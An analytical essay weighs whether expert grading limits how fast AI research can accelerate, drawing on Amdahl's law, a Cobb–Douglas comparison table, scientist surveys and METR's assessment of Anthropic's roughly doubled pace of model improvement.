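Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, state the general worry about science: speeding up some tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. For expert judgment to be such a bottleneck in AI research, four things have to be true:

1. AI research depends on judgments that no program can check.
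2. AI models can't make these judgments well enough to replace experts.
3. Experts can't make them much faster than they do now.
4. The rest of the research has to wait for them.

The argument combines claims from several people, who don't necessarily accept all of it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer support for the first two premises. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their CRUX project tests whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In its first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

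This is evidence that the agents weren't yet good researchers, but not that reviewing slowed anyone down. A reviewer can often reject a bad paper quickly. Reviewing would become more of a bottleneck if agents produced many papers good enough to need careful reading. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the tests with better models, so the result may not last. They stress a different bottleneck, how fast people and organizations can change, which affects what AI does to society more than how fast AI improves.

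METR has more direct evidence on whether models can do the evaluators' job. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks are part of expert evaluation, so experts still seem to be needed for some of it.

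The second premise is weaker for judgments whose outcomes can be measured quickly. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts when a program scored the results. The harder cases are judgments that nobody can test soon, such as whether a research direction will still look worthwhile in two years.

It is less clear whether experts could work much faster. A model can find the relevant passages or point out likely mistakes, and if this halved GDPval's review time, the limit for a flawless model would double to 7.4. But the earlier experiments with AI help found that people also accepted some of the AI's mistakes. Experts may also decide to check less. In more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT, Liao and colleagues found that the scientists followed up on its output after about a third of requests, and more often when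 a request needed greater scientific expertise.

If experts gave a full GDPval-style review to one output in three, the limit would be about 11. But follow-ups in ChatGPT aren't really comparable to full reviews, because a follow-up can be a quick request for clarification, and scientists may check an answer without telling ChatGPT. Liao and colleagues have ties to OpenAI, and everyone in their study had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, so other scientists may be more cautious.

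The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Only training strictly has to wait for each grade, and developers rarely use experts directly for training.

### Ways to avoid the wait

Having many experts grade at once doesn't reduce the number of rounds of grading. If a project needs 20 rounds, each depending on the one before, and a single grading takes 109 minutes, the grading takes at least 36 hours no matter how many experts there are.

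Researchers can also continue as if the work will pass. If the experts approve, no time has been lost. If they don't, the researchers have to go back to where they were when the grading started. The average delay is then

chance of rejection × time until the verdict

With a 20% chance of rejection and a 10-day wait, the average delay is 2 days rather than 10. In the 100-day project above, this would raise the limit on the total speed-up from 10 times to 50 times. Computer processors do something similar when they start running instructions before it is certain those instructions will be needed.

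The drawback is the computing power wasted on work that has to be thrown away. AI agents can run many experiments in ten days, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats computing power for experiments as about as important an input as researchers' labor. Continuing is therefore most attractive when rejection is unlikely and the next experiments need little computing power.

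Proxies can guide the work between expert checks, and statistical corrections can reduce how many answers experts have to grade at each check. But if models improve twice as fast, evaluators need about twice as many checks per year to notice, at the same stage of development, that a model grader no longer agrees with experts.

Finally, developers can skip expert grading and know less about their models. Amdahl's law limits them only if they keep the slow step. A developer in a close race has an obvious reason to skip it, especially if the grading would mainly benefit outsiders who want to know whether the model is safe. But the information is still needed. A developer that skips a check on a misleading experiment saves a week now, but may lose much more time later if it builds on the result.

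I'm not convinced that expert grading puts a hard limit on the pace of all AI research, since most of these methods are already in use.

### A growing backlog in other sciences

If checking were holding research back, work waiting to be checked should pile up. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, looked for this in a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they spent substantial time verifying its output. Nearly half also said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble's (2026) interview with Codreanu.

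Codreanu and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks are moving to later stages of research, especially physical experiments and validation. This fits Amdahl's law, but science can speed up even while a backlog grows. A laboratory that used to have 10 ideas a month and test all of them might now have 15 and test 12. Its backlog would grow by three ideas a month even though it tests 20% more. It may also test better ideas, since it has more to choose from.

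The survey also doesn't show how much of the wait is for expert judgment. An untested hypothesis is usually waiting for an experiment, and faster laboratory equipment could shorten that wait without any expert grading faster. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, compares biomedicine with mathematics, where a program can often check a candidate solution at almost no cost as soon as an AI system proposes it. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

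AI research falls somewhere between the two. Many of its experiments run entirely on computers and produce a score, so the backlog in biology laboratories is weak evidence that AI developers face one too. The comparison is closer when judging whether a result is important or whether an evaluation measures the right thing, because more computing power doesn't settle those questions.

### Anthropic's faster progress

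The best public evidence from inside an AI developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people there, and reviewed internal data. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

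The public estimate relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

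Expert grading evidently didn't prevent this acceleration, but the doubling is weak evidence of how close the limit is. Expert grading matters least for well-specified tasks, and METR says their connection to broader real-world abilities is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own evidence that AI progress has accelerated, since progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. By Amdahl's law, research could also double in speed even if up to half of the original time stayed fixed.

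Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Her reasoning has three steps:

- Better algorithms are only one source of progress, along with more computing power for training. To double overall progress, improvements in algorithms have to come roughly two to three times as fast.
- Finding those improvements takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor speeds up, the labor speed-up has to be the square of that number, or about four to nine.
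- Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so sustaining the faster pace takes even more labor. Cotra's rough estimate is a factor of ten, close to the twelve that Anthropic's staff have informally reported.

If AI has sped researchers up by a factor of ten and Amdahl's law applies to their labor, the tasks that AI hasn't sped up, including any grading that people still do at the old speed, can have taken at most 10% of researchers' time before the speedup. That would leave only a little room for expert judgment to be a bottleneck at the current pace. But the estimate is very uncertain, and researchers may have reached that speed partly by checking less.

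Cotra's model also treats bottlenecks differently from Amdahl's law. In a strict bottleneck, nothing can replace the slow task. In a post on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, Thomas Kwa discusses what happens if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. A commenter explained that if that work used to take half of the researchers' time, faster coding can at most double their output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the post's assumptions and conclusion.

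Cotra instead uses a Cobb–Douglas model, a standard formula in economics that lets more of one input partly make up for less of another. Applied to expert judgment with a weight of 10%, it becomes

total speed-up = (speed-up of everything else)^0.9 × (speed-up of judgment)^0.1

The table compares the two models when judgment doesn't speed up at all. The 10% figure is an illustration, not an estimate by Cotra or Kwa.

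| Speed-up of everything else | Total with a strict bottleneck | Total with Cobb–Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 501 |

The models barely differ at a speed-up of two, so a modest acceleration can't show which is right. At a speed-up of a thousand, they differ by a factor of about 50. Which one is right depends on whether researchers can make up for scarce judgment by running more experiments. That seems plausible when each experiment ends in a reliable score, because researchers can try a hundred ideas and keep the best, but much less plausible when someone has to judge which of the hundred results are good.

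People who expect very fast progress tend to think that no bottleneck will stop it soon. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Anthropic may be less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, where AI automates AI research, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear. Both predictions depend on the acceleration continuing well beyond a factor of two, where a fixed human step such as expert grading would start to matter more.

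METR found that AI working entirely by itself can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of specific bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether expert grading was one of them.
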